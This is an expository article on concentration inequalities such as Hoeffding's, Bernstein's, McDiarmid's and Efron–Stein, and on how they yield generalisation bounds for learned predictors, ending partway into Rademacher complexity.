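# Concentration inequalities for functions that are not sums, and the generalisation bounds built on them

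## Averages, training error and the problem of a learned predictor

A concentration inequality is an upper bound on the probability that a random quantity falls far from its mean. The classical ones concern averages of independent observations. For example, they show that if a fair coin is tossed 10,000 times, the probability that the share of heads falls outside the range 0.48 to 0.52 is below 0.0007. The law of large numbers and the central limit theorem describe how such averages behave as the number of observations goes to infinity, whereas a concentration inequality holds for every finite number.

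Statisticians build confidence intervals from these bounds, and computer scientists use them to analyse randomised algorithms. Learning theorists, who study algorithms that learn from data mathematically, want to bound the gap between a trained predictor's error on its training data and its error on new data. Training error is an average, but the classical inequalities do not apply to it because the algorithm used the same data to choose the predictor. One way around this is to use inequalities for functions of independent observations that are not sums. The best known is Colin McDiarmid's, from 1989.

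### From a tail bound to a guarantee

A tail bound is an upper bound on the probability of a deviation of at least ε, and it shrinks as ε grows. Setting the bound equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives a guarantee. For example, if each of $n$ independent observations has variance $v$, then by Chebyshev's inequality their average lies ε or more from its mean with probability at most $v/(n\varepsilon^2)$. Setting this equal to δ gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{v/(n\delta)}$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average lies within that distance of its mean.

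A variable between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so for $n = 10{,}000$ such observations and a failure probability of $\delta = 0.01$, Chebyshev's inequality gives a margin of 0.05. The margin has $\sqrt{\delta}$ in its denominator, so it grows to 5 when the failure probability is one in a million, which is useless for a quantity that never exceeds 1.

The exponential-moment method, or Chernoff method, removes this weakness. (Herman Chernoff published it in 1952 and credited Herman Rubin.) It starts from Markov's inequality: a non-negative variable reaches a level $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Apply this to the exponential of the deviation, with a free positive number $s$:

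$$P(X-E[X]\ge t)=P\left(e^{s(X-E[X])}\ge e^{st}\right)\le e^{-st}\,E\left[e^{s(X-E[X])}\right].$$

The inequality holds for every positive $s$, so one picks the $s$ that makes the right-hand side smallest. If $X$ is a sum of independent terms, the exponential of the sum is a product, and independence makes the mean of that product equal to the product of the means. Each mean involves only one term and can be bounded separately.

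Without independence, an average may not concentrate around its mean. If we toss a fair coin once and copy the result (0 or 1) 10,000 times, each copy has the distribution of a fair coin toss, but the average is always 0 or 1, exactly 1/2 from its mean.

### Hoeffding's inequality and sub-Gaussian variables

Wassily Hoeffding supplied the control of a single term in 1963. Hoeffding's lemma concerns a variable $Z$ with mean zero and values in an interval $[a,b]$:

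$$E\left[e^{sZ}\right]\le e^{s^2(b-a)^2/8}.$$

Seldin (2025) gives the full proof in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*. The proof bounds the exponential curve on $[a,b]$ from above by the straight line joining its endpoints. Taking the mean and then the logarithm of this bound gives a function of $u=s(b-a)$ whose value and slope are both zero at $u=0$ and whose second derivative is at most 1/4. By Taylor's theorem, the function is at most $u^2/8$.

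Multiply the lemma over $n$ independent terms $X_i$ with values in $[a_i,b_i]$, take $s=4t/\sum_i(b_i-a_i)^2$, and Hoeffding's inequality follows:

$$P\left(\sum_i X_i-E\Big[\sum_i X_i\Big]\ge t\right)\le \exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_i(b_i-a_i)^2}\right).$$

For the average of $n$ variables between 0 and $M$, this means that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the mean exceeds the average by no more than

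$$M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 10,000 observations and $\delta=0.01$, the one-sided margin is 0.0152. A two-sided guarantee needs $\ln(2/\delta)$, which widens the margin slightly to 0.0163. The margin now depends on the failure probability through a logarithm, so a one-in-a-million guarantee widens the one-sided margin only to 0.026. Halving the margin takes four times the data, and a margin of 0.01 at $\delta=0.01$ takes about 23,000 observations.

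For fair coin tosses, the exponential moment method gives a margin of 0.0152, while the normal approximation gives 0.0116. The first margin is wider because the exponential moment does not capture a factor in the normal tail. The difference is modest for learning theory. According to *On Hoeffding's inequalities* (Bentkus, 2004), Hoeffding's bounds were not improved until 1995, when Michel Talagrand inserted missing factors into two of them.

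The argument used the interval only to bound the exponential moment, so it extends to any variable with a bound of the same form. A variable $X$ with mean $\mu$ is called sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if $E[e^{s(X-\mu)}]\le e^{\sigma^2s^2/2}$ for every real $s$. A normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$ satisfies this with equality, and the Chernoff method gives every sub-Gaussian variable the tail bound $P(X-\mu\ge t)\le e^{-t^2/(2\sigma^2)}$. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer point out in *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) that the proof of Hoeffding's inequality amounts to showing that a variable with values in $[a,b]$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $(b-a)/2$, and that the squared parameters add when independent variables are summed. Some common variables are not sub-Gaussian. For example, the square of a standard normal variable has an infinite exponential moment for $s\ge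 1/2$, and its tail is heavier than the sub-Gaussian bound allows.

### Bernstein's inequality

Hoeffding's inequality is loosest when $\sigma^2$ is far larger than the variance. Bandeira and colleagues illustrate this with a variable that equals 0 most of the time and otherwise +1 or −1 with equal chance. Suppose it is non-zero one time in a hundred. The sum of 10,000 independent copies has standard deviation 10, so a sum of 50 or more in absolute value should be very rare. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range from −1 to +1 and bounds the probability by 1.76, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of about 0.00004.

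Bernstein's inequality uses the variance in the step where Hoeffding's lemma uses the range. If a centred variable $Z$ has variance $v$ and never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, then its higher moments obey $E[Z^k]\le M^{k-2}v$. Summing the series for the exponential gives, for $s$ between 0 and $3/M$,

$$E\left[e^{sZ}\right]\le\exp\left(\frac{s^2v}{2(1-Ms/3)}\right).$$

For small $s$ this is nearly the exponential moment of a normal variable with the true variance $v$. The Chernoff method then yields the following form: with probability at least $1-\delta$, the mean exceeds the average of $n$ independent terms by no more than

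$$\sqrt{\frac{2v\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{M\ln(1/\delta)}{3n}.$$

With variance 0.01, Bernstein's inequality gives a margin of 0.0030 + 0.0002, or about 0.0032, nearly five times smaller than Hoeffding's 0.0152. (A common, slightly looser version has 2/3 in place of 1/3 and gives 0.0033.) Hoeffding's inequality would need more than 200,000 observations to match it. At the largest possible variance, 1/4, the square-root term equals Hoeffding's margin, so the added $1/n$ term makes Bernstein's inequality very slightly worse. As the variance falls towards zero, the $1/n$ term dominates and the margin shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$.

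A practitioner rarely knows the variance. Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil showed in 2009 how to use the sample variance instead. In the version that Seldin quotes, a sample variance of 0.01 gives a margin of 0.0045 on the yardstick. This is wider than the margin for a known variance, but it keeps most of the improvement that comes from using the variance.

### Risk, training error and the gap

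A learning algorithm receives $n$ observations $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$, for instance photographs with their labels, drawn independently from one unknown distribution. It returns a predictor $h$. The loss $\ell(h,z)$ is the penalty that $h$ incurs on observation $z$; it lies between 0 and $M$, and in classification it is often simply 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Two averages of the loss matter:

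$$R(h)=E[\ell(h,Z)],\qquad \hat R(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(h,Z_i).$$

The true risk $R(h)$ of a predictor $h$ is its mean loss on new data, which nobody can compute without knowing the distribution. The empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is its mean loss on the sample. The generalisation gap is $R(h)-\hat R(h)$ for the predictor that the algorithm learned. A large positive gap means that the predictor does much worse on new data than on the sample.

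Suppose first that someone fixed $h$ before the data arrived. Then

$$R(h)-\hat R(h)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(R(h)-\ell(h,Z_i)\big),$$

an average of independent terms, each with mean zero and a range of at most $M$. Everything above applies. A classifier that errs on 5% of 10,000 fresh test examples has, with 99% confidence, a true error of at most 6.5%. If its true error is about 1%, its zero-one loss has variance of about 0.01, and the smaller Bernstein margin is available. (The 99% refers to the draw of the sample. The true risk of a fixed predictor is a fixed number.) The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses this case as a guide to the rates one can hope for with learned predictors: $1/\sqrt n$ when the empirical risk is large and $1/n$ when it is very small. It is a guide only, since the derivation needs a predictor that does not depend on the data.

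### When the data choose the predictor

Most algorithms choose $h$ using the data instead of fixing it in advance. Empirical risk minimisation, the simplest of them, returns the predictor with the smallest empirical risk in some class. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the Hoeffding margin for a fixed parameter and then notes that it does not apply to the empirical risk minimiser, which depends on the data.

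A small example makes the difference visible. Let the observations be numbers $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ between 0 and 1 with mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. The predictor is a constant $a$, the loss is $(Y-a)^2$, and least squares picks the sample mean $\bar Y$. Then

$$\hat R(\bar Y)=\frac1n\sum_i(Y_i-\mu)^2-(\bar Y-\mu)^2,$$

$$R(\bar Y)=v+(\bar Y-\mu)^2,$$

$$R(\bar Y)-\hat R(\bar Y)=\Big[v-\frac1n\sum_i(Y_i-\mu)^2\Big]+2(\bar Y-\mu)^2.$$

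The bracket is the gap for the constant predictor $\mu$, which does not depend on the sample, so it is a centred average as before. The remaining term, $2(\bar Y-\mu)^2$, arises only because the predictor was fitted to the sample. Compared with using $\mu$, fitting lowered the empirical risk by $(\bar Y-\mu)^2$ and raised the true risk by the same amount. Each $Y_i$ now affects the gap both through its own loss and through $\bar Y$. Expanding the extra term gives products $(Y_i-\mu)(Y_j-\mu)$ for every pair of observations, so the effect of changing one observation depends on the values of the others, which cannot happen in a sum of functions of single observations.

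The extra term has little effect in this example. Its mean is $2v/n$, which for fair coin labels is 0.00005 when $n=10{,}000$, about 300 times smaller than the Hoeffding margin, and 0.05 when $n=10$. For these labels $(Y_i-1/2)^2$ always equals 1/4, so the bracket is zero and the gap consists entirely of the part that is not a sum.

With a richer class of predictors, the training error can be useless as an estimate of the expected error. Seldin describes a learner that tries to predict from a student's identity number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are $2n$ students, the sample consists of $n$ random draws with replacement, and the class contains every mapping from numbers to "even" or "odd". Some mapping fits the sample perfectly, so the empirical risk is zero. But at least half of the students never appear in the sample, and the learner can only guess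 their birthdays, so its expected error is at least 1/4. For 10,000 draws from 20,000 students, about 61% remain unseen and the expected error is about 0.30. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to the training error would wrongly give an error below 0.016 with 99% confidence.

The proof fails at the product step because all the terms $R(h)-\ell(h,Z_i)$ now share the same data-dependent $h$, so they are no longer independent. They also no longer have mean zero, which Seldin explains by exchangeability. If $h$ is fixed, a new observation can be exchanged with any sampled one without changing $h$, but if the algorithm learned $h$ from the sample, the exchange may produce a different $h$.

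*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026), a paper on judging classifiers by their accuracy, cautions that the fixed-predictor rule is not automatically a guarantee when the same sample is used to fit and evaluate the classifier. The paper keeps the rule as a diagnostic and checks by simulation how often it holds.

The traditional fix is to require the bound to hold for every predictor in the class at once, including whichever one the algorithm picks. For a class of $K$ predictors, adding up the $K$ failure probabilities replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ by $\ln(K/\delta)$. A thousand candidates raise the yardstick margin only from 0.015 to 0.024, but for the birthday class $K$ is $2^{20{,}000}$ and the margin is 0.83, which is valid but of little use. For infinite classes, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, plays the role of $\ln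 K$. The version that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* uses as its reference gives linear classifiers on ten features a margin of 0.28. These margins depend on the size of the class and not on the algorithm, so two algorithms with the same class get the same margin even if one is much more cautious than the other.

We can instead treat the gap as a single function of the $n$ observations and ask how much it moves when one of them changes. In the least-squares example, replacing one $Y_i$ moves the gap by less than $3/n$, or 0.0003 when $n = 10{,}000$. Suppose the birthday learner answers "even" for every unseen student. Replacing one observation then leaves its training error at zero and changes its predictions for at most two of the 20,000 students, so the gap moves by at most 0.0001. Neither gap is a sum, but since no single observation has much influence on either, we might expect both to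 stay near their means, which are about 0.00005 for least squares and 0.30 for the birthday learner. Bounding the mean is a separate task, and some algorithms do much better on it than others. For the fluctuation around the mean, the sum seems to have mattered only because it limits the influence of each observation. What condition on a general function of independent observations can replace the sum, and how close can the resulting inequality come to Hoeffding's and Bernstein's margins?

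## McDiarmid's inequality, 1963 to 1989

One condition that can replace the sum is a direct limit on the influence of each observation. Let $f$ be a real-valued function of $n$ observations. It satisfies the bounded-difference condition with constants $c_1,\dots,c_n$ if replacing observation $k$ changes $f$ by at most $c_k$, whatever values the other observations have:

$$|f(x_1,\dots,x_k,\dots,x_n)-f(x_1,\dots,x_k',\dots,x_n)|\le c_k\quad\text{for all }x_1,\dots,x_n,x_k'.$$

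For a sum whose terms lie in $[a_k,b_k]$, the constants are the ranges $b_k-a_k$. McDiarmid's inequality applies to any $f$ with this property, provided that the observations are independent:

$$P\big(f(X_1,\dots,X_n)-E[f]\ge t\big)\le\exp\left(-\frac{2t^2}{\sum_k c_k^2}\right).$$

This is Hoeffding's inequality with $c_k$ in place of the range of term $k$, and the constant 2 is the same. Solving for the margin shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the function exceeds its mean by no more than

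$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2}\sum_k c_k^2}.$$

If every $c_k$ equals $M/n$, this margin equals the Hoeffding margin for an average, so it is no wider for a function that is not a sum. For $n=10{,}000$, the gap of the birthday learner, with $c_k=1/n$, exceeds its mean by more than 0.0152 with probability at most 0.01. The least-squares gap, with $c_k=3/n$, has a margin of 0.046 at the same probability.

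### From Hoeffding's remark to McDiarmid's survey

Hoeffding's *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963) contained the main ingredient of McDiarmid's 1989 paper. It also treated some sums of dependent terms, such as averages over all pairs of observations. Boucheron, Lugosi and Massart (2012), in *Concentration inequalities*, trace the later method to Hoeffding's remark that his inequality still holds for a martingale with bounded increments. A martingale is a running total whose next increment has mean zero given everything that has happened so far, like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The increments can depend on one another, because the gambler may choose each stake based on earlier results.

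Kazuoki Azuma's *Weighted Sums of Certain Dependent Random Variables* (1967) made the bound explicit. If an increment $D$ has mean zero given the past and never exceeds $K$ in absolute value, then the mean of $e^{sD}$ given the past is at most $e^{s^2K^2/2}$. Azuma used this to prove limit theorems on how fast weighted sums of such increments can grow, but did not consider functions of independent observations.

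Boucheron and colleagues date the first martingale methods for functions that are not sums to the 1970s and say that the methods' power took some time to become apparent. McDiarmid's 1989 survey for combinatorialists, *On the method of bounded differences*, gave the inequality its usual form. These inequalities share an origin, so their names have become confused. In *Probabilistic Methods in Combinatorics*, Zhao lists "McDiarmid's inequality", "Azuma–Hoeffding inequality" and "bounded differences inequality" as names for the same result.

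### The proof

The proof turns $f$ into a martingale by revealing the observations one at a time. Hsu (2024), in *McDiarmid's Inequality*, writes it out in full. Let $g_k$ be the mean of $f$ given the first $k$ observations:

$$g_k=E[f\mid X_1,\dots,X_k].$$

Before anyone sees an observation, the best prediction of $f$ is $g_0=E[f]$. When all are known, $g_n=f$. The increments $D_k=g_k-g_{k-1}$ telescope:

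$$f-E[f]=D_1+D_2+\dots+D_n.$$

Each $D_k$ has mean zero given the first $k-1$ observations, because $g_{k-1}$ already averages over everything that $X_k$ might turn out to be.

The next step bounds the range of $D_k$. Fix the first $k-1$ observations at $x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}$. Then $g_{k-1}$ is a constant, and $D_k$ varies only with $X_k$. For two possible values $a$ and $b$ of $X_k$, the corresponding values of $D_k$ differ by

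$$E\big[f(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},a,X_{k+1},\dots,X_n)-f(x_1,\dots,x_{k-1},b,X_{k+1},\dots,X_n)\big].$$

The two terms inside the mean differ only in observation $k$, so the bounded-difference condition limits their difference to $c_k$ for every outcome of the later observations, and hence on average. Given the past, $D_k$ therefore lies in an interval of length at most $c_k$. Hoeffding's lemma, applied conditionally, gives

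$$E\left[e^{sD_k}\mid X_1,\dots,X_{k-1}\right]\le e^{s^2c_k^2/8}.$$

The increments need not be independent, so the exponential moment does not split into a product at once. Instead one peels off the increments from the last to the first. Given $X_1,\dots,X_{n-1}$, only $D_n$ is still random, so

$$E\left[e^{s(D_1+\dots+D_n)}\right]\le e^{s^2c_n^2/8}\,E\left[e^{s(D_1+\dots+D_{n-1})}\right].$$

Repeating this $n$ times gives the bound $\exp(s^2\sum_kc_k^2/8)$. The Chernoff method then bounds the tail by $\exp(-st+s^2\sum_kc_k^2/8)$. Setting $s=4t/\sum_kc_k^2$ minimises this and gives McDiarmid's bound. Applying the argument to $-f$ gives the same bound for the lower tail.

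The proof uses independence to bound the range of each increment. The displayed difference has the same later observations $X_{k+1},\dots,X_n$ in both terms, which is valid only if their distribution is the same whether $X_k$ equals $a$ or $b$. The copied coin of the previous section violates this condition. Every $c_k$ is $1/10{,}000$, but revealing the first toss moves the conditional mean from 1/2 to 0 or 1, so the first increment has range 1.

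The constant also depends on the length of the interval. An increment with mean zero and range $c_k$ never exceeds $c_k$ in absolute value, so Azuma's bound applies with $K=c_k$. Its exponent is then $-t^2/(2\sum_kc_k^2)$, a quarter of McDiarmid's, which makes the margin twice as wide. *Exponential Inequalities in Nonparametric Estimation* (Devroye, 1991) gives a statistical example, the total absolute error of a kernel density estimate (a smoothed histogram). Changing one of the $n$ observations changes this error by at most $2/n$. With 10,000 observations, McDiarmid's inequality puts the error within 0.033 of its mean with 99% confidence, whereas a bound Devroye published in 1988 gives 0.13.

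Devroye treated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the distribution function of a sample and the true one. Changing one observation moves this distance by at most $1/n$, so McDiarmid's inequality bounds its deviation from its mean. A theorem that Pascal Massart proved in 1990 bounds the distance itself, with the same factor of 2 in the exponent, but neither result implies the other.

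### The Efron–Stein inequality

McDiarmid's inequality needs a worst-case constant for every observation. A result from 1981 bounds the variance without one. It came from the jackknife, John Tukey's method for estimating the variance of a statistic from a single sample. The statistician leaves out each observation in turn, recomputes the statistic and adds up the squared deviations of the recomputed values from their average. Efron and Stein (1981), in *The Jackknife Estimate of Variance*, proved that this estimate is on average too large, or at best exact, for every statistic that treats its independent and identically distributed observations symmetrically. (Strictly, the theorem concerns the variance of the statistic on $n-1$ observations.)

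An upward bias is a defect in an estimate but an advantage in a bound: the variance of a complicated function is at most the mean of a sum of squared effects of single observations. Steele (1986), in *An Efron-Stein Inequality for Nonsymmetric Statistics*, dropped the symmetry and replaced each observation instead of omitting it. Let $f^{(k)}$ be the value of $f$ after a fresh, independent draw of observation $k$. Then

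$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\le\frac12\sum_kE\left[(f-f^{(k)})^2\right]=\sum_kE\left[\mathrm{Var}_k(f)\right],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_k(f)$ is the variance of $f$ when one redraws only observation $k$ and holds the others fixed. The two forms are equal because the variance of any variable is half the mean squared difference between two independent copies of it. The total $\sum_k\mathrm{Var}_k(f)$ is the sum of conditional variances. It is itself random, since the effect of redrawing one observation may depend on the others, and the Efron–Stein inequality uses its mean.

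Lugosi (2004) derives the result in *Concentration-of-measure inequalities* from the same increments $D_k$. Each increment has mean zero given the earlier ones, so the product of any two different increments has mean zero and $\mathrm{Var}(f)=\sum_kE[D_k^2]$. Each $D_k$ is the average, over the observations not yet revealed, of the difference between $f$ and its mean over $X_k$ alone. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, so $E[D_k^2]\le E[\mathrm{Var}_k(f)]$.

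For a sum, the averaging changes nothing and the inequality holds with equality. Gábor Lugosi concludes that sums are, in a sense, the least concentrated functions of independent variables. Interaction between observations makes the inequality strict. For example, let $f$ be the number of different faces that appear when two fair coins are tossed, which is 1 or 2 with equal chance. Its variance is 1/4. Redrawing either coin with the other fixed also gives a variance of 1/4, so the Efron–Stein bound is 1/2. The first toss alone gives no information about $f$, so the conditional mean stays at 1.5, $D_1$ is zero, and all the variance comes from $D_2$.

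Under the bounded-difference condition, $\mathrm{Var}_k(f)$ is the variance of a variable in an interval of length $c_k$, which is at most $c_k^2/4$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Var}(f)\le\frac14\sum_kc_k^2.$$

The variance bound $\sum_kc_k^2/4$ agrees with McDiarmid's inequality in the constant as well as the order, because the bound $\exp(s^2\sum_kc_k^2/8)$ in the proof of that inequality is the exponential moment of a mean-zero normal variable with this variance. The constant took a few years to reach. For equal constants $c$, Devroye's survey reports a variance bound of $nc^2/2$ from Steele's version of the Efron–Stein inequality, half of what the original version had given, and then proves $nc^2/4$ directly from the increments.

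Boucheron and colleagues show that no factor smaller than 1/4 works in general. An example is bin packing, which means fitting $n$ items with sizes between 0 and 1 into as few bins of size 1 as possible. Changing one item changes the number of bins by at most one, so the variance is at most $n/4$. If each item has size 0 or 1 with equal probability, the number of bins is the number of items of size 1, and its variance is exactly $n/4$.

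The Efron–Stein inequality bounds only the variance, so a tail bound has to come from Chebyshev's inequality, which gives a margin of 0.05 instead of 0.0152 when $c_k=1/n$. Efron–Stein is useful when many observations could each have a large effect but cannot all have one at once. Boucheron and colleagues give the example of the largest eigenvalue of a symmetric random matrix with independent entries between −1 and 1. Replacing one entry moves the eigenvalue by at most 2. Setting $c_k=2$ for every entry bounds the variance by the number of free entries, which is 5,050 for a 100 by 100 matrix. But the effect of an entry is also at most about four times the product of two coordinates of the leading eigenvector. Since the squares of these coordinates add up to 1, the squared effects add up to at most 16, which bounds the variance for a matrix of any size.

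### How loose the margin can be

The number of distinct values in a sample is not a sum, because a draw adds to the count only if no other draw produced the same value. Changing one draw changes the count by at most one. For $n=10{,}000$ draws, McDiarmid's inequality gives a margin of $\sqrt{10{,}000\times\ln(100)/2}$, or 152, and the variance bound $n/4$ gives a standard deviation of at most 50.

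Both figures are the same for every distribution of the draws, but the true spread depends on the distribution. The table compares three cases. In the mixed case, each draw has probability 1/2 of being one particular value and otherwise comes from a population so large that repeats practically never happen. In the student case, the draws are uniform over 20,000 student numbers, as in the birthday example. In the last case, each draw is only the last two digits of a student number, which leaves 100 equally likely values.

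| Distribution of the draws | Mean count | True standard deviation | Efron–Stein bound on it | Approximate true margin at $\delta=0.01$ | McDiarmid margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed: one common value, the rest new | 5,001 | 50 | 50 | 116 | 152 |
| 20,000 equally likely values | 7,870 | 33 | 49 | 77 | 152 |
| 100 equally likely values | 100 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0 | 152 |

In the mixed case, the count is almost a sum of coin tosses, and McDiarmid's margin is about as tight as Hoeffding's is for coins. With 20,000 students, the margin is twice as wide as necessary. Knowing the conditional variances would hardly help there, because the Efron–Stein bound is also loose. Both are loose because the draws interact. A draw matters less when other draws are likely to produce the same value, and averaging over those draws reduces the increments $D_k$. With 100 values, the probability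 that any value is missing is below $10^{-41}$, and McDiarmid's margin exceeds the largest possible count.

Two features of the inequality cause this. First, $c_k$ is a supremum over all configurations. With 100 possible values, a single draw can still change the count, but only if none of the other 9,999 draws produced the same value, which essentially never happens. Second, the bound does not depend on the distribution of the observations, so it must hold for the mixed case, where it is nearly tight, and cannot be smaller for the others. Much of the later work addresses one of these features. Some inequalities replace $c_k^2$ with conditional variances, and others allow configurations where the difference is large or unbounded.

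In harder problems the true spread may be unknown, so it is difficult to tell how loose the inequality is. One example is the length of the longest common subsequence of two strings, which is the longest string that can be obtained from both by deleting symbols and is used to measure their similarity. In an earlier paper, Steele had used the Efron–Stein inequality to show that for random strings of length $n$ the variance of this length grows at most linearly in $n$. Two strings of 10,000 fair coin tosses each give 20,000 observations with $c_k=1$, so the variance is at most 5,000 and McDiarmid's margin is 215, which is small beside a typical length of around 8,000. Václav Chvátal and David Sankoff conjectured from simulations that the variance grows more slowly than $n^{2/3}$, in which case the linear bound is of the wrong order.

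The length of the longest increasing subsequence of $n$ random numbers is known to have variance of order $n^{1/3}$, which is about 22 for $n = 10{,}000$. Bounded differences give an upper bound of $n/4$, or 2,500. Boucheron and colleagues reduce the bound to the mean length, about $2\sqrt n = 200$, by using the fact that removing a number outside a given longest subsequence leaves the maximum length unchanged.

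### Constants that depend on the distribution

One way to use the distribution of the observations, when it is known, is to improve the constant 2 in McDiarmid's inequality. This work uses a second proof of the inequality, which Katalin Marton developed in the 1990s. The proof compares the joint distribution $\mu$ of the independent observations with any other distribution $\nu$. If $X$ is drawn from $\mu$ and $Y$ from $\nu$ jointly so that their coordinates coincide as often as possible, then by the bounded-difference condition the means of $f$ under the two distributions differ by at most $\sum_kc_kP(X_k\ne Y_k)$.

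Pinsker's inequality bounds each mismatch probability through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the mean under $\nu$ of the logarithm of the density of $\nu$ relative to $\mu$. The divergences of the separate coordinates add up to the total, so

$$|E_\nu[f]-E_\mu[f]|\le\sqrt{\frac12\sum_kc_k^2\,D(\nu\|\mu)}.$$

A duality formula turns this into the exponential-moment bound of the martingale proof. The method also works for some dependent variables. Chazottes, Collet and Redig (2026) prove in *Gaussian concentration, integral probability metrics, and coupling functionals for infinite lattice systems* that, for variables on an infinite grid, a mismatch bound of Marton's kind in every finite region is equivalent to an inequality of McDiarmid's form, possibly with a different constant.

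The bound does not depend on the distribution $\mu$ because Pinsker's inequality uses the same constant for every $\mu$. Erik Ordentlich and Marcelo Weinberger sharpened Pinsker's inequality in 2005 for a known $\mu$. If the observations are tosses of a coin that shows heads with probability $p$, the factor 2 in McDiarmid's exponent becomes $\ln((1-p)/p)/(1-2p)$, a constant that goes back to Michael Kearns and Lawrence Saul in 1998. It equals 2 for a fair coin and 4.7 for $p=0.01$. For the average of 10,000 tosses with $p=0.01$, the margin at $\delta=0.01$ falls from 0.0152 to 0.0099. The same proof works for every bounded-difference function of the tosses. Bernstein's inequality gives a much smaller margin, 0.0032, for an average with the same variance. The sharpened bound is looser because it relies on a single quadratic bound on the logarithm of the exponential moment, which has to hold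 for all $s$, including the large values that matter only for extreme deviations.

Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar (2026), in *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence*, a paper from October 2026, investigated whether another divergence gives more. The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is

$$D_\alpha(\nu\|\mu)=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\int\left(\frac{d\nu}{d\mu}\right)^{\alpha}d\mu.$$

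The Rényi divergence $D_\alpha$ of order $\alpha<1$ is never larger than the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so Marton's inequality with $D_\alpha$ on the right would be stronger, up to the constant. Esposito and colleagues prove that no such inequality holds for general functions, with any constant. In their counterexample, $\mu$ is the distribution of $n$ fair coin tosses. For $\nu$, one can toss the coins as usual with probability 1/2 and otherwise set them all to heads. Each coordinate differs between $X$ and $Y$ with probability at least 1/4, so for $n=10{,}000$ the squared mismatch probabilities add up to at least 625. The Rényi divergence of order 1/2 stays at about 0.69 as $n$ grows, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence for $n=10{,}000$ is about 3,465, large enough for Marton's inequality to hold.

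The proof must cover even this odd $\nu$. It needs only the distributions obtained by reweighting $\mu$ with $e^{sf}$, but $\nu$ is one of them when $f$ equals 1 if every toss shows heads and 0 otherwise. This $f$ satisfies the bounded-difference condition with $c_k=1$.

The refinement therefore covers only sums $f_1(X_1)+\dots+f_n(X_n)$ of bounded functions of single independent observations. For a sum, the observations stay independent under the reweighted distribution, and the Rényi divergences of independent coordinates add up. For the average of coin tosses with $p<1/2$, Esposito and colleagues prove that the new bound is strictly smaller than the Kearns–Saul bound for every deviation between 0 and $1-2p$. With $p=0.1$ and a deviation of 0.4, the exponent per toss is 0.32 in McDiarmid's inequality and 0.44 with the Kearns–Saul constant. The new exponent lies between 0.44 and the exact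 Chernoff value of 0.51, which is easy to compute for coin tosses and gives the strongest bound of the four.

A continuous example uses variables between 0 and 1 with density proportional to $e^{-12x}$. The new bound on the probability that the average of ten of them reaches 1/2 is 68 times smaller than the bound from the Kullback–Leibler divergence. These gains do not extend to the gap of a predictor fitted to the sample, because that gap is not additive even in the least-squares example. Its margin still depends on how small one can make the worst-case constants $c_k$ for the algorithm.

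## First uses in learning theory, 2000 to 2002

Applying McDiarmid's inequality to the generalisation gap requires constants $c_k$ for a quantity that depends on everything the algorithm did with the data. Learning theorists found two ways to get them. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) bounds the largest gap of any predictor in the algorithm's class, which doesn't depend on the predictor the algorithm chooses and changes by at most $M/n$ when one observation changes. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) derives the constants from a bound on how much the learned predictor's loss can change when one training observation changes.

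### The largest gap in a class

Let $\mathcal H$ be the class of predictors from which the algorithm chooses, and let

$$\Phi=\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\big(R(h)-\hat R(h)\big).$$

The learned predictor belongs to the class, so its gap is at most $\Phi$. Now replace one observation. The true risks stay the same, because they depend only on the distribution. Each empirical risk is an average of $n$ losses between 0 and $M$, of which only one changes, so it moves by at most $M/n$. If every number in a collection moves by at most $M/n$, so does their supremum. Hence $\Phi$ satisfies the bounded-difference condition with $c_k=M/n$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, for all $h$ in the class at once,

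$$R(h)-\hat R(h)\le E[\Phi]+M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is Hoeffding's margin for a single fixed predictor, which is 0.0152 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.01$. It is the same for a class of one predictor as for the $2^{20{,}000}$ mappings of the birthday example, because the richness of the class affects only the mean $E[\Phi]$.

An older device, symmetrisation, bounds this mean. Imagine a second sample $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ from the same distribution. The true risk of $h$ is the mean of its average loss on this second sample, and the supremum of a mean is at most the mean of the supremum, so

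$$E[\Phi]\le E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\ell(h,Z_i')-\ell(h,Z_i)\big).$$

Swapping $Z_i$ with $Z_i'$ reverses the sign of term $i$ and leaves the joint distribution unchanged. One may therefore multiply each term by a random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, without changing the right-hand side. Splitting the supremum into one part for each sample gives

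$$E[\Phi]\le 2\,\mathrm{Rad}_n,\qquad \mathrm{Rad}_n=E\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,\ell(h,Z_i).$$

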